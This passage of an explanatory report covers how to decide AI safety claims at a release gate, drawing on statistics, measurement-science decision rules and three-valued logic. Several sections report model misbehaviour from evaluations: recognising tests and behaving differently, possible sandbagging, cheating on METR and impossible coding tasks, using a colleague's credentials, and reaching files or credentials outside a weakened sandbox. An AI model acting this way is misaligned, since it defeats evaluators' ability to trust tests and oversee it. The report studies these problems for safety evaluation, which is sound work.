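All these calculations assume independent tests. Benchmark authors often write a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size.

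Suppose the 300 prompts for claim B consist of 30 templates with ten versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 300 prompts provide about as much evidence as 158 independent ones. The upper bound after a run with no failures is then about 1.9% instead of 0.99%, so claim B is undecided. The correction is approximate, but any positive correlation makes a run with no failures weaker evidence.

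It can matter whether a test counts prompts or responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a reference refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%, so a claim that the share is below 1% would be undecided. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and users receive individual responses. Readers cannot calculate the share of harmful responses from the published count, because it does not include how many of the five were harmful for each prompt.

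The prompts also have to represent the requests the claim covers. A clean run on one kind of request sets no limit on the harm rate for another kind unless somebody can show that the two are related. Kaur compared AdvBench and another attack benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, but they were meant to represent attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

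A model that detects tests can break both assumptions, because its test answers no longer reflect how it behaves in use. For example, a model might comply with 5% of harmful requests from users but recognise nine out of ten test prompts and refuse those. It would then comply with 0.5% of test prompts overall, and would have a 22% chance of refusing all 300 prompts in a test. If it could not recognise tests, that chance would be about one in five million.

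If the model recognised every test prompt, it would produce a clean run however many prompts it was given. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so 300,000 prompts would be no better as evidence than 300. Kaur argues more generally that when a model adopts a single strategy for a whole test, the results are evidence only about that strategy, so further prompts eventually stop adding evidence about the model's safety. The confidence bounds do not reflect this problem, because they keep shrinking as the sample grows even though they now describe only how the model behaves under test.

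### Decision rules from measurement science

Laboratories that check instruments and manufactured parts face the same difficulty with measurements close to a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), a reprint of the guide JCGM 106, sets out several decision rules. The most basic, *simple acceptance*, accepts an item if its measured value is within the limit. When the value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%.

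Other rules use a *guard band*, the range between the legal or technical limit and the value at which the inspector changes the decision. In *guarded acceptance*, the band lies on the permitted side of the limit, and an item passes only if its measured value is better than the limit by at least the width of the band. In *guarded rejection*, the band lies on the forbidden side, and an item fails only if its measured value is worse than the limit by at least that width.

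The guide illustrates guarded rejection with speeding. Suppose the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit should issue tickets only at measured speeds of about 107 km/h or more. A driver measured at 104 km/h was probably speeding but would not get a ticket.

A guard band thus determines who has the burden of proof. In the speeding example, the police have it. ISO 14253-1, a standard for manufactured parts, uses guarded acceptance by default when somebody wants to show that a part conforms, so uncertainty counts against that person. The version described in the OIML guide used a band two standard uncertainties wide, which limits the chance of accepting a bad part to 2.3%. The 2017 version has a narrower band and allows a chance of up to 5%, according to *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of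 Conformity* (2019) from ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories.

ILAC also describes a rule with four outcomes. Measurements outside the guard bands get a "pass" or a "fail". A measurement within a guard band gets a "conditional pass" if it is on the permitted side of the limit and a "conditional fail" if it is on the other side. The table shows how each rule would classify claim B, with the 95% confidence bounds as the edges of the guard bands.

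| Rule | 0 in 300 | 2 in 300 | 4 in 300 | 8 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Guarded acceptance | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Guarded rejection | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Four outcomes | Pass | Conditional pass | Conditional fail | Fail |

The rules differ only in the two middle columns, where the three-valued verdict is undecided. Guarded acceptance treats an undecided claim as a failure, so a gate that uses it is fail-closed. Guarded rejection gives every undecided claim a soft pass. Simple acceptance passes or fails an undecided claim depending on which side of the limit the observed rate falls, and someone who sees only its "pass" cannot tell whether the test found two harmful answers or none.

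A conditional pass at least keeps that information, but its name is too reassuring. In ILAC's worked example, a pass has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, while a conditional pass close to the limit can have up to a 50% chance. A release gate that treats a conditional pass as a pass is using simple acceptance.

Statistics cannot determine which of these rules a gate should use. The OIML guide calls the choice of limits "business or policy decisions", because it depends on the consequences of error. ILAC insists that the laboratory and its customer agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement, since the same value can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wide one. A developer who chose the rule after seeing two harmful answers in 300 could get whichever verdict it preferred.

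### Testing again after an undecided result

The natural response to an undecided verdict is to run more tests. ISO recommends planning for this from the start with a two-stage procedure, in which testers run the second stage only if the interval from the first includes the limit. This gives products that narrowly meet the specification a better chance of passing, but it also slightly improves the chance for products that narrowly miss it. The standard provides a one-stage procedure for anyone who cannot accept that.

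Unplanned repeat tests can raise the chance of error much further. Suppose a developer tests a model on fresh batches of 300 prompts until one batch produces no harmful responses, and reports only that batch. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing each batch, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one batch in ten.

Keeping all the data reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Under the ordinary 95% rule, claim B passes with no harmful answers in 299 tests, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. Each check alone has an error rate of just under 5%. But if a developer runs the three checks in order and stops at the first pass, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has a 9.3% chance of passing. With no limit on the number of checks, it would eventually pass.

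ISO's *Statistical methods* (2003), the earlier edition of the standard, required that later, more precise measurements should not change the status of an item already declared conforming. A verdict reached by testing until the results look good is unlikely to meet this requirement.

The simplest valid plan divides the 5% allowance between the checks. For example, the developer could plan two separate batches, each with a 2.5% chance of error. Each batch would then need 368 clean tests instead of 299. Clinical trials use more efficient versions of this idea, called group-sequential and alpha-spending designs, which fix in advance how much of the allowance each interim check may use.

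Another method is the *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so testers can look after each result and stop whenever they like. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a different quantity, the chance that the next session with an AI system contains a kind of failure that testers have not seen. The method works like a series of bets that this chance is below a given value. The bets lose money while new kinds of failure keep appearing and make money once new kinds become rare. If the bets make enough money, testers can conclude that the chance is below that value.

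The method gives a valid verdict, but it can take a long time. Li and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. They also proved that if the true chance is only just below the chosen limit, any valid method may take arbitrarily long to stop. Their bound could not verify claim B however many sessions it used, because an agent that failed in the same known way in half its sessions would have a high harm rate but a very low chance of a new kind of failure.

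Repeat testing is also unreliable if the developer changes the model between tests. Suppose the developer finds harmful answers to two of 300 prompts, trains the model to refuse those two, and runs the same 300 again. A clean result would mainly show that the training worked on those two prompts. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a stricter procedure for agents that modify themselves. The developer fixes the metrics and margins, freezes the modified agent, and only then draws a fresh sample of tests. If anyone uses the results to change the agent again, that sample no longer counts as fresh, and the new version needs either another sample or a method that accounts for the reuse.

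Lonkar's paper is also a single-author preprint, and its only experiment is a simulation. The rule about fresh samples doesn't depend on that experiment, because it follows from the independence that every bound in this section assumes. Under this rule, with a limit of 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 new clean tests after each fix to verify the claim for the corrected model.

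## Why claims about frontier models come back undecided

A larger sample can settle claim B, but many claims about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) remain undecided for reasons other than sample size. Running the same test on more prompts won't help if the claim is vague or the model has found a way to cheat. The table lists the main causes, using the example of claim C, that the chat model lacks the ability to give serious help with biological weapons.

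| Cause | How it could leave claim C undecided | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is too vague | Nobody has defined "serious help" | Rewrite the claim and set standards for accepting and rejecting it |
| The developer withholds the evidence | Outsiders see a summary but not the questions or scores | Confidential review, or a weaker claim |
| The test is too easy or too short | The model answers every textbook question, but might still be unable to guide a real project | Harder and longer tasks |
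| The testers did not draw out the model's full ability | The model fails, but might succeed with better tools or instructions | More skilled attempts, using methods that work on a model known to have the ability |
| The model recognises or games the test | The model holds back, or gets the answers without solving the problems | More realistic tests, repaired tests, and evidence from real use or from inside the model |
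| The check broke or time ran out | A fault spoils the results, or the release date comes first | Repair the check and run it again, or wait |

### Vague claims

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about that risk. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

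She proposes producing more evidence before trying to verify anything. She wants companies to publish much more detail about the risk and what they do about it, and outside investigators to form hypotheses and look for ways to test them, as scientists do in a young field. This seems right for claim D, that the model has no hidden goals, because there is no agreement on what would verify it. There is less reason to wait on claims A and B, which auditors could check now.

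Dividing an argument into numbered claims doesn't make it precise enough to refute. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it updated a numbered argument that the risk from misaligned behaviour was low. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic accepted that the model's greater abilities had weakened several of the claims, but thought the remaining evidence was more than enough. Thezvi broadly agrees, but worries that an argument updated this way could stay in use after it stops being credible, because each change looks too small to matter. Anthropic could reduce that danger by stating in advance which results would make it give up the conclusion.

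A claim can also be vague even when the score behind it is precise. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic as saying that a model "safer than its predecessor" is one that scored better on tests somebody built. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals, but it would fail users who needed help. Testers have to decide which behaviour matters before they can tell whether a score settles the claim.

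### Withheld evidence

When a developer withholds its evidence, outsiders may be unable to decide a claim, even if the developer considers it settled. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that this happens most often with the claims that matter most, a pattern they call "evidential inversion". For an ordinary image-recognition result, researchers usually publish the code, the model and the test set. For a test of how a model responds to harmful requests, they tend to publish only a summary statistic, and for experts' attempts to get a model's help with weapons, a prose description without the protocol.

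This ranking is the authors' judgment, based partly on two transparency surveys. One of them, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100 and found that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

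Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would normally publish everything needed to repeat the test. If that would be dangerous, a confidential panel would examine the material instead. If the panel could not see the material either, the authors could mention the claim as context, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

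The panel is the hardest part to set up, because few reviewers are qualified and many of them have ties to the companies. The proposal would exclude anyone who had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years, and would cover at most five papers a year at first. The proposal would not bind a developer that published its claims on its own website. But whoever runs a release gate could still adopt just the rule for the most restricted level, and not count any claim whose evidence no outsider has seen.

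Outside evaluators may also have to withhold evidence. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk had been redacted. Readers therefore can't fully check the reasons for those conclusions. Two months earlier, Cotra had argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell good evaluators from lenient ones, though she acknowledged that redactions would sometimes be necessary.

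### Easy tests and missed abilities

Developers often test for a dangerous ability with an easier task that any model with the ability should be able to do. If the model fails, and the testers elicited its best performance, it probably lacks the ability. If it passes, the claim that it lacks the ability is undecided, because the real task is harder. These tests therefore stop being informative as models improve and begin to pass them.

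Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model's scores had roughly reached the point where Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that it could automate an entry-level researcher's job. The model also scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, so that test could no longer measure progress. To assess the model's research ability, Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could fully automate the job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it might come close with sufficiently powerful ones. These employees knew the job and the model, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it.

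Their doubt about tools had some basis. On one research task, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) as with the standard one, so anyone who saw only the standard result would have badly underestimated the model. Anthropic also tested whether the model could plan undetected sabotage. It concluded that the results were unreliable because it had drawn out too little of the model's ability, and it had no other test ready.

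Developers can find some abilities they would otherwise miss by testing a version of the model that they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did this, and counted the best score from any version it tested. These steps don't help if nobody has thought of the right method to elicit an ability, or if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging by having another model grade 1,000 test transcripts, and found no explicit cases. It also checked about 200 tasks for scores that fell during training, and found eight. It could explain six by refusals, scores already near the maximum, or a quirk of the model. The other two concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought the declines were harmless variation, but conceded that subtle sandbagging could escape this kind of check.

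### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test or uses methods the task forbids.

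METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

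Suppose a release gate had depended on the claim that the model's time horizon was under 100 hours. The same test runs would verify the claim if METR counted cheating as failure, but leave it undecided if METR excluded the runs with cheating. If METR counted cheating as success, the estimate would be well above 100 hours, but also far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR had a standard method, but it did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

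Counting cheating as either a failure or a success depends on a guess about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure underestimates a model that could have, and counting it as a success overestimates one that could not.

The better remedy is to repair the test and run it again, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised the test and obtained its answers. In a multi-agent version of the test, Anthropic's checks flagged 11 problems that the agents had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight, so counting all 11 as failures would have been wrong in most cases. Long software tasks are more expensive to rerun than web searches, though, and a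 model might find another way to cheat.

Clearer instructions can also reduce cheating. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated 50% of the time by default, but 23% of the time when Anthropic told it not to and asked it to report unreasonable tasks. Evaluators can safely add such an instruction to a test of what the model can do honestly, but it would defeat the purpose of a test of whether the model cheats without being warned.

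METR still reached a conclusion about the wider question. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones.

This reasoning is sensible because a release decision can rest on several kinds of evidence, and METR had lost only one. But the company under evaluation supplied the test scores, and a past trend can't show whether a new model departs from it. METR also assumed that existing models could not fully automate AI research. Its conclusion was therefore a considered judgment rather than a time-horizon result.

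METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and reported making no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

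Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, got access to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and to another version two days later. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, meaning no flagrant pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, but the model often stated that it might be in a test.

Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. In a statement that Anthropic printed in the system card, Apollo asked readers not to count the tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Claim D is hard to decide because a model with a hidden goal might also behave well when it suspects a test.

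By 6 February, less than two weeks after Apollo first got access, Anthropic had released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard. It relied on other evidence, some of it from ordinary use, where the model had less reason to suspect a test. Staff had used versions of the model for their own work and reported hundreds of observations, while another model monitored about 10% of its actions in Anthropic's coding tool. The reports and monitoring revealed reckless behaviour, such as using a colleague's login credentials without permission, but no sign of systematic deception. Anthropic also reviewed training data and conversations from an outside trial, and ran about 2,400 automated investigations of the model's behaviour.

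The UK government's AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether an early version of Opus 4.5's successor would sabotage research on AI safety, and found no instances. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked it directly, it identified a single test conversation as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Counting only the mentions would have suggested that evaluation awareness was falling. The institute cautioned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident of not getting caught.

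Anthropic also tried to measure how much evaluation awareness affected the results. Its researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, one implying a test and the other not, and recorded the difference in the network's internal activity. They then repeated some of the tests with that pattern suppressed. As a control, they also suppressed unrelated patterns, in case interference of any kind changed the model's behaviour.

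Suppressing one of the four patterns moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. Suppressing the others had much smaller effects. In three tests that gave the model opportunities to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero throughout.

Anthropic offered two explanations for the increase. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the tests suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, in which case that suspicion would also help it recognise harmful requests in deployment. The suppression was also limited, because stronger interference would have produced garbled or otherwise unusual answers.

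Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was not preventing it from learning about important alignment problems. This does not contradict Apollo, which was describing only its own tests. The combined evidence is fairly strong against frequent or easily provoked misbehaviour but much weaker against a hidden goal that the model would act on only very rarely, so claim D would still be undecided.

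### Newer models and the effect of suspicion

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some comfort from the model's obvious faults. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, the company would probably also detect something worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. This is reasonable as long as nobody takes obvious misbehaviour as evidence of good intentions. A clean result may therefore be hard to interpret unless evaluators have deep access to a developer's internal systems.

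Anthropic encountered a version of this problem in November. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model, with stronger safeguards on Fable, the version available to everyone. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox meant to confine the models. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic said made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

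The improvement could therefore come from better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from a different set of Anthropic's tests. An automated judge, using readings of each model's internal activity, estimated that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5 broke out of the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios, even though its awareness score was almost the same as that of Mythos 5.1. This suggests that awareness does not explain the whole improvement, although the comparison is rough because the awareness scores come from different scenarios.

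Cheema mainly complains that Anthropic reported little about whether awareness of being tested made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the other results for the effect of awareness. The remedy is to vary the model's belief that it is being tested while keeping everything else the same, as Anthropic's suppression experiment on Opus 4.6 tried to do.

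A simpler version needs no access to the model's internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to use a forbidden shortcut and added one line to tell the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment, so peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison shows that Fable 5.2 can behave much better when told about a test, but it doesn't measure how often the model detects one unaided. If Fable 5.2 had always recognised the test and acted on that, the extra line would have made no difference.

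### Broken checks and short deadlines

A broken check can leave a claim undecided even if the claim is precise and the test well designed. In a trial of whether Mythos 5.2 could help experts with difficult biological work, the teams reported significant operational problems. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, the problems came from particular products and tools, so they did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. If these problems slowed the teams down, the trial would have underestimated how much the model could help. A developer can fix this by repairing the tools and repeating the trial.

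Lack of time is even easier to fix in principle, since the developer can delay the release. Apollo said only that developing the experiments would take a long time, not that its questions about Opus 4.6 were unanswerable. The alignment claim was undecided at release, but nobody had shown it to be unverifiable. Waiting has drawbacks, however, and in this case nobody could promise that the new experiments would work.

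### Whether undecided verdicts are becoming more common

Nobody seems to have counted undecided verdicts across models, so the evidence that they are becoming more common is indirect. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report as concluding that reliable testing before release has become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic also repeated an earlier statement that confidently ruling out its next danger thresholds was becoming "increasingly difficult". In June, it judged that Mythos 5 could not help create novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

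Evaluation awareness also seems to be increasing. In cheema's comparison, the automated judge found that this awareness had shaped a choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, the earliest model, and the share rose with each release to 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic expects the problem to grow, according to a translated statement in Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*. Cheating rates vary too much between developers to show a single trend. On a new benchmark covered in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, they range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

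Most of this evidence comes from one company, and it may partly reflect that company's fuller reporting. A developer that runs more tests and describes their faults will appear to have more undecided claims than one that publishes a few scores. The count also depends on how many claims a developer makes, because one that makes no precise claim about hidden goals has no verdict on them to report.

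An undecided verdict on a claim that a model lacks an ability may be temporary. A weak model fails even the easy tests, which verifies the claim, and a strong enough model demonstrates the ability, which refutes it. The verdict is most likely to be undecided for models between these two levels, and Anthropic's models may now be in that range for several abilities. Claim D does not follow this sequence. A more capable model will probably be better at recognising tests, so its good behaviour in them will be weaker evidence about its goals.

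## Combining verdicts on several claims

A release usually depends on several claims. In the ledger for the chat model, claims A and B are verified and claims C and D are undecided, so whoever runs the release gate needs a rule for combining the four verdicts into one.

### Kleene's tables

The logician Stephen Kleene introduced suitable rules in 1938, while studying computations that may never return an answer. In *Many-Valued Logic*, Marcos, Přenosil and Egré present them by ranking the three values from false (0) through undecided (½) to true (1). An "and" statement takes the lowest value among its parts, and an "or" statement takes the highest. "Not" turns x into 1 − x, which swaps true and false and leaves undecided unchanged.

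The table gives the results for two claims, in either order. Kleene's rules are the "strong" ones.

| Verdicts on the two claims | Strong "and" | Strong "or" | Weak "and" | Weak "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, verified | Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Verified, undecided | Undecided | Verified | Undecided | Undecided |
| Verified, refuted | Refuted | Verified | Refuted | Verified |
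| Undecided, undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Undecided, refuted | Refuted | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Refuted, refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |

The ½ only marks a position in the order and is not a probability. If two independent claims each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 25%. Kleene's "and" instead gives ½ for any number of undecided claims.

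The weak tables are also named after Dmitry Bochvar, who published them in 1938. In these tables, one undecided part makes the whole undecided, whatever the verdicts on the other parts. Bochvar was working on paradoxes such as "this sentence is false", and it is reasonable to treat a sentence with a meaningless part as meaningless.

The strong tables are the better choice for evidence. Suppose testers have obtained real help with a biological weapon from the chat model, which refutes C, while D remains undecided. No later finding about hidden goals can make "C and D" true, so the strong table marks it refuted. The weak table marks it undecided, so a fail-open gate using that table would release a model already known to be dangerous. A text from the Open Logic Project makes the same point about two procedures running in parallel. Once one part of an "or" comes back true, there is no need to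 wait for the other.

Kleene also required his tables to be "regular". *An Introduction to Kleene Logics, Class One* (Paoli, 2026) states this condition in terms of rows and columns. In effect, if a combined claim has a definite value while one of its parts is undecided, it must keep that value however that part is later settled. New evidence about an undecided claim can therefore settle an undecided combined verdict but can't reverse a definite one, as long as the other verdicts stay the same.

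### "And" and "or" in the four-claim example

If the release requires all four claims, the combined verdict for the chat model is undecided, because the lowest verdict among the four is undecided. Verifying C would not change this while D stayed undecided, but refuting any of the four would change the combined verdict to refuted.

The developer may be able to replace C with a claim that is easier to verify. Let S be the claim that the safeguards around the model stop users from getting serious help with biological weapons. The danger is under control if the model lacks the ability (C) or the safeguards hold (S), so the release can depend on "C or S" instead of C. An "or" claim takes the highest verdict among its parts, so verifying S is enough, even if C is undecided. Developers have released models on arguments of this form.

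A developer who relies on this form of argument has to keep checking S for as long as the model is in use, because if somebody later finds a way around the safeguards, S is refuted and "C or S" becomes undecided again. The argument also does not help establish D, because safeguards against misuse by users do not address the model's own goals.

"And" and "or" also differ in how errors add up. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of verifying a false claim. If "A and B and C and D" is false, at least one of the four claims is false, and the gate can verify the whole only by wrongly verifying that claim, so the chance of a false verification is still at most 5%. But if "C or S" is false, both parts are false, and wrongly verifying either one verifies the whole, so the chance can be as high as 10%. The developer can avoid this by dividing the 5% allowance between the two checks, as in repeat testing,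 or by deciding in advance to rely on S alone.

### Long lists of required claims

A safety case may require many more than four claims. If it requires 20, and each has an independent 95% chance of being decided, the chance that all of them are decided is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If all the claims are true and no verifier wrongly refutes one, the combined verdict would be undecided about 64% of the time. For a 95% chance of deciding all 20, each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being decided.

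The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic. A single cause, such as evaluation awareness, can leave several claims undecided together. If all 20 were always undecided together, the chance of deciding them all would be 95%. It is also easier to reach a verdict on an unsafe system, because refuting one claim is enough.

The chance of a wrong refutation also grows with the number of claims. If each of 20 true claims had an independent 1% chance of being refuted by mistake, the combined claim would have an 18% chance of the same error. Each added claim therefore makes a fail-closed gate harder to pass, even for a safe system, which gives developers a reason to make fewer claims.

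### What Kleene's rules miss

Kleene's rules combine verdicts without using the content of the claims. If D is the claim that the model has a hidden goal, "D or not D" is true whatever the facts are. But when D is undecided, so is "not D", and "or" takes the higher of the two verdicts, so the whole statement is undecided too. The encyclopedia entry *Many-Valued Logics* notes that Kleene's strong logic has no logical truths. This follows from the tables, because a statement built with "and", "or" and "not" is undecided whenever all its parts are.

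The same problem can affect a real safety case. Suppose the developer argues that either the model lacks the ability and the safeguards hold, or it has the ability and the safeguards hold. This means the same as "the safeguards hold". But if the safeguards claim is verified and the ability claim is undecided, Kleene's rules make the long version undecided and the short version verified, so the combined verdict depends on the argument's wording.

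A more thorough method is to check whether the combined claim is true under every way of settling the undecided claims. LTL₃ similarly considers every possible continuation of an unfinished run. Two undecided claims give four cases to check, and 20 give about a million, which a computer can easily handle. Kleene's rules are simpler, but they may return "undecided" when this method would reach a decision. They never verify or refute something that it would leave open. They could therefore make a fail-closed gate block a system unnecessarily, but could not make it release a system that the more thorough method would block.

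### Conflicting evidence

A claim can be undecided because there is too little evidence or because the evidence conflicts. In 1975, the logician Nuel Belnap considered a computer that answers questions using information from several sources that may contradict each other. He proposed giving each statement one of four values, depending on whether the sources report it as true, false, both, or neither.

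For claim C, a verdict of "both" might mean that one team obtained dangerous help from the model and another team, working from the same notes, could not. The teams should then compare their methods. If the verdict is "neither", more tests are needed.

Belnap's tables can give odd results at a release gate, though. If one claim has the value "both" and another has "neither", joining them with "and" gives "false". The first claim supplies evidence against the whole, and there is no evidence for the whole because the second claim has none. The gate would then report a refutation even though no claim was "false" on its own. Calling the whole undecided and recording the conflict as the reason is safer.

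*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers. The system marks a claim "Unverified" if the evidence is too thin, and "Questioned" if the evidence on each side is equally strong or if the paper's authors might be able to resolve a specific doubt. One paper reported a score of 368.72 on a measure of image quality where lower is better. Two reruns of its code gave 392.46 and 390.18, and the system could not explain the gap, so it marked the performance claim "Questioned".

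### Rules in recent checkers

Two of the automated checkers introduced earlier use Kleene's strong "and". *FinVerify* has five groups of checks on a financial answer, including whether the figures come from the right period and use matching units. It rejects the answer if any required group proves a violation. Otherwise, it abstains if any required group could not finish, and accepts only if they all pass. *EPOCH* combines its checks the same way and keeps the last candidate that passed until a new one passes, so an undecided candidate never replaces a verified one. The earlier candidate is still only as trustworthy as the checks it passed. Other systems, such as the access-control language XACML, offer a choice of combining rules.

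FinVerify abstains when no check applies to a claim, and the system described by Yue and colleagues leaves such a claim "Unverified". A gate that followed ordinary logic would accept the claim. By convention, an "and" with no parts is true, because nothing in it is false.

FinVerify's results show that a strict rule depends on the accuracy of the verdicts it combines. The paper reports a test on 357 answers from financial agents, 190 of them wrong. FinVerify accepted 21 of the wrong answers, while a language model acting as judge accepted 120. But of the 167 correct answers, FinVerify accepted only 69 and rejected 65, while the judge rejected 12. Language models extract the figures and claims that FinVerify's deterministic checks examine, so an extraction error could produce a false "proof" of a violation, but the paper does not analyse the wrong rejections in detail. The comparison also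 favours FinVerify somewhat, because its designers developed the five groups from the same 190 wrong answers and gave it filing tables that the judge could not see.

Yue and colleagues tried three standards for combining the checks that apply to a claim. The lenient standard requires at least one check to find enough evidence for the claim, the moderate standard requires two-thirds of them (rounded up) to do so, and the strict standard requires all of them. The moderate and strict standards are the same when only one or two checks apply. Even the lenient standard is stricter than a logical "or", because an unresolved contradiction still prevents the system from marking the claim "Supported".

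The system's answers were compared with human labels on claims from 300 papers. Under the moderate standard, the system supported 77.6% of the sound claims and 6.8% of those that people had marked as flawed or questionable. The lenient standard raised these figures to 84.7% and 10.4%, or about 290 more sound claims and 110 more bad ones. Both rates were lowest under the strict standard. Moving from the moderate to the lenient standard might be a good trade for a reviewer who will read the evidence anyway, but a poor one for a gate that releases a system without further review.

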